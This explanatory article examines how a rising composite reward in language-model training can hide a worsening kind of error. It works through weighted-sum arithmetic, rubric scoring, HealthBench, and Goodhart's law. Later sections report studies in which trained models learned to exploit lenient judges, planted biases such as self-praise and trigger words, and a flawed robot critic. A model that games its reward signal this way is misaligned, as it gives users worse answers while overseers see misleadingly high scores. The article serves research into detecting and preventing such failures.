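# When a Rising Total Reward Score Hides a Worsening Type of Error

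## How a total score can rise while one kind of error gets worse

A composite reward is one number that combines several quality scores, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Developers use composite rewards to train language models and to rank the finished ones. An error category is a named kind of mistake that evaluators count separately, such as invented facts, omissions or security flaws. A category regression occurs when an error category becomes more common from one version of a model to the next, regardless of how the composite reward changes. Training uses only the total, which can rise even when one of the scores in it falls.

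### From answers to a single number

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to a prompt, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The process then repeats with new prompts. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the whole answer usually gets one score, whereas older uses of reinforcement learning often gave a score at every step. A thousand-word answer with one false sentence gets a single score that doesn't identify the false sentence.

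For mathematics and code, a program can often score an answer by checking the result. For most other writing no such program exists, so developers have long used a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. A newer option is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt or task. Each criterion is a single requirement that an answer either meets or fails. A judge, usually another language model, decides which criteria the answer meets, and an aggregation rule combines the verdicts into one number. Lambert reprints a rubric for a prompt in which a museum curator requests five obscure artifacts. One criterion, that the answer give exactly five artifacts, is presence-based because it rewards an answer for containing something. Criteria that reward an answer for avoiding something are absence-based,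 such as this rubric's requirement to leave out irrelevant details.

Many experiments with rubrics use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward counts only relative to the group's average. Training makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely.

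Most training methods based on human preferences also include a KL penalty. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, normally the model at the start of the run. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. The starting model is called the untrained model, although it has already learned to write from enormous amounts of text and lacks only the reinforcement learning discussed here.

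There is little reason to expect the KL penalty to prevent category regressions, because it limits how far training moves the model and contains no term for any particular kind of error. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the penalty acted much like stopping training early, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study focused on medical answers, similarly reports that a stronger penalty restored the quality that training had damaged, but only when it was strong enough that the model stopped learning.

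### The arithmetic

In its simplest form the composite reward is a weighted sum,

$$R = \sum_k w_k s_k,$$

where $s_k$ is the score for quality $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. If the weights stay fixed, the change between two versions of a model is

$$\Delta R = \sum_k w_k \, \Delta s_k.$$

Suppose a model summarizes documents, and its developers check each summary for coverage (does it include the main points?), fluency, and faithfulness (does the source support everything in it?). The model's score on each criterion is the share of summaries that pass.

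| Quality | Weight | Before | After | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.5 | 60% | 80% | +0.10 |
| Fluency | 0.3 | 80% | 90% | +0.03 |
| Faithfulness | 0.2 | 90% | 70% | −0.04 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.81 | +0.09 |

The total goes up by nine points. Unfaithful summaries go from 10 percent to 30 percent, so they triple.

The gains in coverage and fluency together add 0.13 to the total, enough to offset a fall in faithfulness to 25 percent. The total would also still rise if faithfulness carried more weight. With the same pass rates, and with coverage and fluency weighted in the same proportion to each other, it rises as long as the weight on faithfulness stays below roughly 0.45.

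Training applies the same arithmetic to single answers. Suppose GRPO compares two fluent summaries of one document. The first covers everything but contains an invented detail, so it scores 0.5 for coverage and 0.3 for fluency, a total of 0.8. The second is faithful but leaves out a main point, so it scores 0.3 for fluency and 0.2 for faithfulness, a total of 0.5. The average is 0.65, so the update makes the first summary more likely and the second less likely. This is compensation, meaning that an answer makes up for a failed criterion by meeting others. A gate, which is a requirement that must be met before other criteria earn any credit, would prevent it here. With a gate on faithfulness, the first summary would score zero.

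### How the loss stays out of sight

The lost quality in the summarization example has a small weight, and real rubrics can be far more lopsided. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found 90.2 percent of the weight on presence-based criteria and 8.6 percent on absence-based ones. Over a training run, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. After weighting, the gain added about 13 points of reward and the drop removed less than 0.2. The two-point drop is small, but a drop ten times as large would still have lowered the total by less than two points.

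A criterion's effective weight can also differ from the weight developers assign it. Some judges give a continuous score instead of a yes or no, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that the gap between the scores for satisfying and not satisfying a criterion can vary across criteria. If a judge gives faithful summaries 0.7 on average and unfaithful ones 0.4, and the stated weight is 0.2, an invented fact lowers the total score by an average of 0.06.

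A quality can also have no weight in the score because nothing measures it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes that compete for a limited resource, but the reward depends on only some of them. They proved that if optimization converges, every attribute the reward omits ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimizer could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, put the freed resource into a rewarded one, and score higher.

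It is less clear how much of that carries over to language models. Real training runs stop well before the limit, and the theorem requires the attributes to compete, which brevity and coverage plainly do but fluency and faithfulness may not. Still, a gap of this sort is easy to find in practice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and added a recommendation for a risky test that the patient did not need. No scoring criterion prohibited the test, and the reward rose by 0.3 points, less than it changed when the answers were only paraphrased.

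Finally, developers may measure the quality but average the bad cases with more common ones. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a clear example. A model that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays had an AUC of 0.87. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so guessing would score 0.5. But 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test set were in images that already showed a chest drain, which is the treatment. The AUC was 0.94 on those images but only 0.77 on images of untreated patients, who were the ones in danger.

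In the summarization example, the faithfulness score could also hide a worsening type of error. Suppose 5 percent of the documents contain a drug dose, and the share of their summaries that get the dose wrong rises from 10 to 50 percent. Overall faithfulness would fall by two percentage points, and the total reward by 0.004.

Current commercial models show this kind of cancellation too. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked successive OpenAI models 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose by 2.3 points in general knowledge, 7.3 in mathematics and 1.9 in instruction following. Yet GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 5.0, 6.0 and 8.3 percent of the questions, respectively, with a statistically significant drop of at least 20 points in the chance of a correct answer. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels a thousand times, the same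 procedure flagged essentially no questions, so sampling noise does not explain the declines.

However, the questions that got worse may have nothing in common, so they may not represent one kind of error. The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, is a closer example of one kind getting worse. Its instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by 0.04 under looser scoring that forgives surface formatting, so nearly all of the decline came from not following the exact format.

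### Trade-offs and accidents

A regression in one category is not always a mistake. A team might decide that 30 percent unfaithful summaries is acceptable in exchange for the extra coverage, because an editor will check every draft against the source anyway and will find missing points harder to spot than invented ones. Another team might have the same numbers but have looked only at the total score of 0.81. Only the first team chose the trade-off, since it measured faithfulness separately, saw the loss, and accepted it.

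Weights of 0.5 on coverage and 0.2 on faithfulness make one point of coverage worth two and a half points of faithfulness. Sometimes that reflects a deliberate decision, but few people who picked those weights would also say that a model with 25 percent faithfulness is just as good as the old one, which the weights imply. Often nobody picked the weights with much care. *Rubrics as Rewards (2025)* has a language model write the rubric for each question and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or pitfall. The instructions define an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response. As Lambert reproduces them, they also allow weights from 1 to 5 for positive criteria but only −1 or −2 for pitfalls. In a plain sum, meeting five optional criteria at weight 1 makes up for missing an essential one at weight 5, which is hard to reconcile with the definition of essential.

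At least one AI developer has publicly admitted overlooking a problem by accident, though the problem concerned usage rather than errors. Xu and Wu cite a July 2026 statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI that before the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, the team had focused on average and median usage and missed cases where usage was much higher.

Researchers disagree about what causes the unnoticed regressions. Some blame the weights, some blame the judge or the list of criteria, and others blame adding up the scores for each criterion.

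### Goodhart's law

The best-known idea in this area is Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In reinforcement learning, the measure is a proxy reward that stands in for what people want. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning (2023)*, optimizing the proxy is expected to help at first, but then its correlation with the true objective breaks down and further optimization does harm.

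Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model (the "gold" model) in place of human labelers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimized language models against these proxies. The gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. They also worked out that, under fairly mild assumptions, noise in the proxy makes the true gain smaller than the proxy score suggests but never turns it into a loss. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain the fall in the gold score. One possible explanation is what *Embedded Agency (2019)* calls extremal Goodhart, where optimization pushes the outputs out of the range in which the proxy and gold scores were correlated.

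Category regression is a narrower problem that only partly overlaps with Goodhart's law. The two coincide when a quality has no weight because nothing measures it, so the reward is an incomplete proxy and training exploits the gap. But if the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 really are what the users want, the move from 0.72 to 0.81 is a true improvement and the proxy still matches the goal, even though unfaithful summaries have tripled. Averaging over common cases can also hide errors without any optimization pressure. The chest-drain result would have been just as misleading if nobody had tried to raise the AUC.

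A standard defence against Goodhart's law is to stop training when some better measure of overall quality peaks, but one category of error can get worse the whole time that measure is rising.

### HealthBench

Much of the evidence on rubrics comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports that it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, the work of 262 physicians in 60 countries. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a company that makes a clinical assistant, describes the scoring. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for all the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available and clipped to the range 0 to 1.

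One of their examples is a patient with hemophilia who has a joint bleed that will not stop and falling blood pressure. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, and it takes away 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The answer mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never said to call anyone. That makes 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, so the score is 0. If the answer had also given the dose, but still no call for help, it would have scored 5 out of 25, or 0.2. Without the negative criterion, it would have scored 0.6. Criteria that take points away can therefore change a score substantially, but HealthBench has relatively few of them. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute 76.1 percent of its weight to presence-based criteria and 22.5 percent to absence-based ones.

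Most of the criteria apply to only one conversation. Another 34, the physician-consensus criteria, recur across conversations and cover matters such as emergency referral, answering under uncertainty and avoiding unsafe advice. The HealthBench Consensus subset contains the 3,671 conversations with at least one positive consensus criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses this subset as a source of held-out criteria, which researchers use to check a model but never to train it. The paper calls the score on the conversation-specific criteria "rubric coverage" and the score on the consensus criteria "appropriateness".

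Physicians disagree somewhat more about the "consensus" criteria than the name suggests. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench (2026)* found a disagreement rate of 22.5 percent across 60,896 physician grades on the 34 criteria, and 25.8 percent for emergency referrals, although *RubricsTree (2026)* calls these criteria deterministic and unambiguous. Physicians may agree that a criterion matters and still differ on whether a given answer meets it. In *Does the Citation Matter? (2026)*, the usual automatic judge, GPT-4.1, matches the physicians' grades with a macro-F1 of about 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement on both "met" and "not met". Averaging over thousands of conversations evens out random disagreement, but it would not remove a judge's systematic leniency towards, say, long answers.

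## The case for training on one weighted total

When GRPO compares a faithful summary with a more complete one that contains an invented detail, the update has to either favor one or treat them as equal, and each option trades off faithfulness against coverage in some way. An algorithm that keeps separate scores for the two qualities only postpones the decision, because it still has to move the model's parameters in one direction. So training will always follow some rule for trading off qualities, even if nobody wrote it down.

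An advantage of a weighted sum is that anyone can read the rule off the weights, argue about it and change it. A reward model trained on human preferences also makes trade-offs, but nobody can look up how many invented facts better structure can offset in its score. If faithfulness has a low weight and falls while coverage rises, that may be the trade-off the designers chose. If they dislike the result, they can raise the weight on faithfulness.

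*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which trains models to search for information before they answer, shows how deliberately a weighted total can be designed. The reward is the accuracy of the answer, from 0 to 1, plus 0.25 times a score for search progress, also from 0 to 1. A fully correct answer therefore always scores higher than a fully wrong one, regardless of search progress. The researchers picked 0.25 after testing several values on saved attempts, mostly from short training runs, to see how often the search bonus would reverse a ranking. The bonus can still outweigh a difference in accuracy smaller than 0.25. For example, an answer with accuracy 0.6 and a perfect search scores 0.85, ahead of an answer with accuracy 0.8 and no search progress.

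### Why one number

There is also a mathematical argument. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of one scalar signal, a scalar being a single number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what preferences must look like for that to be true. Four of their five conditions are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

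- Completeness: for any two outcomes, you prefer one or you are indifferent.
- Transitivity: if you like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, you like A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

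Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks outcomes as if by the expected value of one number. The fifth axiom concerns how value builds up from step to step, so a judge who scores a whole answer at once doesn't need it.

Under these conditions, a developer can't hold that an invented drug dose and a clumsy sentence have no common scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to deny that goals can be incomparable or incommensurable. But training compares the two errors anyway, so this objection seems weaker in practice than in philosophy.

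The bigger gap is that the theorem guarantees a single number, which need not be a weighted sum. For example, a reward of 1 for a summary that is both faithful and complete, and 0 for any other, satisfies every axiom but isn't a weighted sum. A weighted sum also assumes that a point of coverage is worth the same whether or not the summary is faithful, which is doubtful if readers can't trust an unfaithful summary.

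### "Reward is enough" and the reply

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the bolder claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. One of its main examples is Go. Earlier researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. DeepMind's AlphaZero had one reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and learned all of these skills because winning requires them. Silver and his coauthors add that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they treat multi-objective learning as a special case.

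AlphaZero is good evidence for simple rewards but little evidence about weighted sums. Its reward needs no weights because the rules of Go define winning, and winning is exactly what the players want, so there is nothing to trade off. If writing were like Go, summaries would become faithful once the reward demanded good ones. But summaries have no final result like a win to measure, so developers build composite rewards for them.

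Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that designers should keep the scores separate, partly for practical reasons. When priorities change, a system that has learned from separate scores can adapt quickly, whereas one that has seen only the total lacks the information to do so. They also don't expect anyone to get the rewards right on the first try, and separate scores help people work out which trade-off led to a bad outcome. Finally, the engineers who build a self-driving car are mostly not ethicists or lawyers, so other people need to see the available trade-offs between travel time and harm before choosing among them.

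They also object that no scalar can, in general, represent the lexicographic ordering some people want, in which one quality has absolute priority and the others only break ties. This is less serious for a rubric with yes-or-no criteria. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 give the top criterion absolute priority within a single answer, because the other two add up to only 3. With 20 criteria, however, the top weight would have to be 524,288 times the bottom one. The priority also doesn't hold for averages. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, if another 10 percent of answers fail the top criterion and another 30 percent meet the middle one, the average loses 0.4 but gains 0.6, so it rises overall.

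The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Vamplew and colleagues would still give their system a utility function to choose between trade-offs, so they agree that it needs a way to rank the options. They dispute whether to combine the scores early and whether to combine them by adding.

### The sum in rubric form

*Rubrics as Rewards*, from the data company Scale AI, uses a normalized version of the sum:

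$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator makes rewards comparable across prompts by turning points into a share of the points available. Without it, an answer to a prompt with 20 criteria could score far higher than an answer to a prompt with 7. GRPO in its original form also divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which cancels the denominator, so there the denominator mainly helps people reading the scores. With a single criterion, that the final answer is correct, the formula reduces to the usual reward for mathematics, which already works.

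For the weighted-sum runs, the Scale AI team set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They worded the pitfalls positively, so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake. Pitfalls therefore counted for much more than the weights of −1 or −2 in the generated rubrics would suggest.

One of their sample rubrics grades answers to a question about how much bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. It has two essential criteria (the right formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. An answer that gets everything right except the recommended dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer with the right dose that skips the calculation steps and doesn't explain why the correction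 is only partial scores 3.9/5.3, or 0.74, so training would favor the answer with the wrong dose. But because the weights are explicit, a designer can discover this with a minute of arithmetic before training starts.

In the experiments, the strongest overall results came from a variant in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, not from the weighted sum. The team describes fixed sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle. Removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2 to 38.8 percent. Perhaps weights matter little, or the language model that wrote the rubrics assigned them badly. An overall HealthBench score can't show whether one kind of error became more common.

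### Composites that raised everything

Training on a weighted total doesn't always make some metric worse, and the case for it would be much weaker if it did. *CellRFT* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that predicts how gene activity in cells changes after an intervention such as suppressing a gene. It first used each of 11 metrics, in three categories, as the only reward. Every run improved the metric it was trained on, but most made others worse. *Arena-T2I Hard* reports a similar problem in image generation, where training on a reward based on human preferences reduced faithfulness to the prompt by roughly 14 percent.

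Yan and her coauthors then combined all 11 metrics in two ways. A flat average gives every metric the same weight, so the category with the most metrics dominates. Their preferred method averages within each category, then across categories.

| Category | Metrics | Weight in flat average | Weight in two-step average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall response | 1 | 9% | 33% |
| Telling interventions apart | 3 | 27% | 33% |
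| Finding the affected genes | 7 | 64% | 33% |

The two-step average improved all 11 metrics, with a mean gain of 6.5 points, compared with 5.9 for the flat average. It also improved three measures that were not in the reward.

Other results in the paper are less favorable. Rewarding only one metric, the overlap between predicted and actual affected genes, also raised all 11 metrics, with a mean gain of 5.2. When the researchers started from a stronger model, the full composite worsened all three metrics for telling interventions apart, although that category had a third of the weight. A composite of only four metrics raised recall, the share of truly affected genes that the model finds, from 0.382 to 0.833, but precision fell below its starting level. A model can raise recall just by flagging more genes, and although precision was one of the four metrics, it had only half the weight of recall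 under the two-step rule.

Several rewards have also risen together in text generation. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained a small language model to rewrite web documents as training text for other models. Its reward was a weighted sum of scores for writing quality, faithfulness to the source, and "data influence", an estimate of how useful the text would be to the model being trained on it. The weights were 1, 1 and 3. All three scores rose, both when the small model rephrased documents and when it turned them into questions and answers.

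The most telling comparison is with a run that left out the faithfulness reward. On a 0-to-1 measure of similarity in meaning, the untrained model's rephrasings scored 0.68 against their sources. Training without the faithfulness reward lowered the score to 0.52, while training with it raised the score to 0.75. As a defender of weighted totals would predict, the category regression in this comparison appeared only when the reward omitted the quality being measured.

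For questions and answers, the share of faithful outputs rose from 34.8 to 96.1 percent. The same judge produced both these figures and the training reward, so the figures may overstate the trained model's faithfulness. A separate check of names and other entities found a smaller improvement, with recall above 80 percent in 76 percent of the trained model's outputs, compared with 62 percent of the untrained model's. The reward was only partly a sum. A rephrasing earned the faithfulness score only if it passed separate checks on meaning, structure and length, so it couldn't make up for failing one by passing the others.

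Yu and Xiong's faithfulness and influence scores were almost uncorrelated, which probably made it easier to raise both. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes a harder case. Its training method rewards a model for correct answers and for reasoning that other models can follow to the same answer. Training could raise either score on its own, but when the two rewards were added together, faithfulness rose only modestly and correctness stagnated.

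### Three policies and a floor

When one version of the model is better on every quality, almost any positive weights will favor it. A weighted sum is tested when the qualities trade off against each other. Suppose training could end in one of three policies, or ways of answering, and a judge grades every summary from 0 to 1 on faithfulness and on coverage. Each policy's grades don't vary from document to document.

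| Policy | Faithfulness | Coverage | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Thorough | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If faithfulness has weight $w$ and coverage has weight $1-w$, the cautious policy scores $w$, the thorough one scores $1-w$, and the balanced one always scores 0.45. Since either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, the balanced policy never has the highest total. But if users need at least 0.4 on both qualities, the balanced policy is the only one they can use.

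This is an example of a limit that Vamplew and colleagues mention. On a graph of the two qualities, the balanced policy lies below the straight line between the other two, so no linear weighting gives it the highest total. If it had scored 0.55 on both qualities, it would have had the highest total for any weight on faithfulness between 0.45 and 0.55.

A defender of the sum can answer that mixing policies gives better averages. If the cautious policy writes half the summaries and the thorough policy writes the rest, both qualities average 0.5, which clears the floor and beats the balanced policy on each. But a reader still gets either a faithful summary that covers nothing or a full one that is worthless as a guide to the source. Training on the sum also wouldn't aim for the mix, because it only ties with the cautious and thorough policies at equal weights and loses to one of them at any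 other weights.

The axioms don't justify the weighted sum either, if the floor applies to each summary. A reward of 1 when both grades reach 0.4, and 0 otherwise, is a single number but not a weighted sum, and it satisfies all the axioms and selects the balanced policy.

A floor on the average, however, can violate independence. Suppose a developer wants as much coverage as possible while keeping average faithfulness at 0.4 or more. She prefers the balanced policy to the thorough one, which falls below the floor. If the cautious policy writes half the summaries in both cases, both mixtures meet the floor, but coverage is 0.5 with the thorough policy and only 0.225 with the balanced one, so her preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such constraints don't always fit their definition of a goal. A developer with a legal limit on the average error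 rate might reasonably keep the limit and give up the axiom.

### What the designers have to know

Designers chose to accept a loss only if they knew roughly what their weights would do. The evidence suggests they may not. Yu and Xiong set their weights by watching validation scores, which they regard as a normal one-time step. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tripling the weight on one quality did not improve that quality compared with equal weights. Designers can still adjust the weights after a trial run, but to do so sensibly they have to look at each error category separately.

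The case for a weighted total also depends on scoring every error that matters. Yu and Xiong could prevent the loss of faithfulness because they knew to measure it.

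## The case that the judge or the list of criteria is at fault

Training discourages only errors that lower the reward. An invented drug dose doesn't lower the reward if the judge overlooks it or if no criterion covers doses. A defender of weighted totals can therefore accept that a rising total hid a worsening type of error and still blame the judge or the list of criteria.

A better judge would catch the overlooked dose, but it couldn't mark down an error that the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment to tell whether the judge or the rubric is at fault.

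### One panel, two tests

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and the other a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded saved versions of the model but was not used in training.

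To test the judges, the panel graded the answers they had graded, using the same criteria, so any disagreement had to come from the judging. To test the rubrics, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without. The same three models gave both verdicts, so a weak judge couldn't explain any difference between the verdicts.

### Credit for criteria that answers don't meet

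The exploitation rate measures how much of the model's apparent progress the panel rejects. Every 25 training steps, the team listed the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums cover every criterion for 300 test prompts. $N_t$ is 1 if the judge has newly credited the criterion, $J_t$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and $w$ is its weight. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40 percent. The rate probably understates the problem, because a criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count as rejected.

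| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Training a larger model didn't help. When the team used the weak medical judge to train Qwen models two and four times as large, the rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

The 65 percent rate covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that most of the model's credits were false. Once the model has learned the criteria it can meet, false credits make up a larger share of the new ones. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, so much of the early progress was real. The score then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training judge's score kept climbing. HealthBench scores peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the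 strong judge, they ended at 0.316.

Mahmoud and his coauthors had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 false credits and a smaller model sort the explanations. They fell into three groups of similar size:

| What the judge did | Share of false credits |
|---|---|
| Gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, such as two of three required items | 36.0% |
| Credited a claim or a reason that the answer never stated | 34.6% |
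| Accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim | 29.4% |

These proportions barely changed during training or between the two judges. All three errors raise the scores of answers that touch on many topics without being exact about any. Crediting content that isn't there also resembles the way judges that check clinical notes tend to overlook omissions.

Because running three frontier models at every check is expensive, the team also tested a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. This "self-internalization gap" should shrink while training teaches the model to meet the criteria. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, whereas the training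 judge's score peaked at or near the end of the run. But the gap depends on the rubric, so it can't warn of an error that no criterion covers.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Ordinary accuracy tests barely showed how differently the two judges would behave. On medical criteria that human experts had also graded, the weak judge's macro-F1 was 76.3 out of 100 and the strong judge's was 80.2, about the same as the panel members' scores. But the weak judge wrongly credited two to four times as many criteria as the strong one on the untrained model's answers, and about seven times as many over the training runs. The two comparisons define false credit slightly differently, but the increase suggests that the model learned what the weak judge would wrongly credit.

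Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of judges and other automatic checkers and concluded that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. For example, when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40 percent of mathematics questions, a Qwen model still scored 72.0 percent on a standard test, compared with 75.9 percent without the flips. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", accuracy was 0.6 percent instead of 85.6 percent. Random errors can still do harm, however, as a Llama model collapsed when Lv's team flipped 30 percent of the rewards.

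*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on rubrics by planting known biases in a judge. In its setup, CHERRL, the training reward is an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer has some irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The researchers recorded the ordinary score separately, so they could see when the model, Qwen3-4B, started exploiting the bias. It did so in six of eight runs.

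| Training data | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploited from step | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |

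On the instruction-following test, the untrained model scored 31.7, and training without a planted bias raised that to 33.3. On HealthBench, the scores were 42.8 and 47.4. So every planted bias made the model worse than clean training did, and four of the six left it worse than before training. This harm could easily go unnoticed on a broad benchmark. The model that learned to praise itself lost 8 points on instruction following but scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3.

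The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means no connection, and a lower one means the feature was more common in bad answers. Biases with low ratios took longest to exploit. A likely reason is that rewarding good answers that already contain the feature makes it more common before the bonus has had much effect. That would make the judge errors in Mahmoud's runs easy to find, because an answer that makes the right specific claim also mentions the right topic. Still, the pattern comes from six runs of one small model.

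### How an accuracy score can hide a blind spot

A judge can pass an accuracy check and still teach one particular error. For example, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images whether the robot has done its task. Successes rose 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 percent, but cases where the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose 10.9 points from 14.1 percent.

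When the team used the simulator's record of task completion as the reward, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. So the judge caused the larger increase in wrong-drawer failures seen when it supplied the reward. That increase also appeared on a real robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 percent of trials before training to 24.2 percent after.

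In a second version of the experiment, with a different starting policy and drawer layout, Robometer had an AUC of 0.813 for telling successes from failures, which looks respectable. For telling successes from wrong-drawer failures, its AUC was 0.372, worse than guessing, so it usually rated the wrong drawer higher. The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong drawer}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}}$$

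Here $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. If $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the judge's AUC on the other failures is 0.92, its overall AUC is 0.2 × 0.372 + 0.8 × 0.92, or 0.81.

A judge doesn't even have to rate an error above success to make it more common. In the first version of the experiment, successes had an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal trained policy multiplies the probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For weak optimization, meaning a large β, this gives

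$$\frac{d \log p_c}{d(1/\beta)} = \bar r_c - \bar r$$

where $p_c$ is how often outcome $c$ occurs, $\bar r_c$ is its average reward, and $\bar r$ is the average over all attempts. Any outcome that scores above average becomes more common. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both did, at the expense of attempts that achieved little.

Developers can check this before training if they can label the failures. Luo and colleagues did so for nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward. The rule's predictions were all correct, and they made seven of them in advance. In some tasks, the relevant average covers only the attempts that an error can replace. In a block-stacking task, they predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. The error rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

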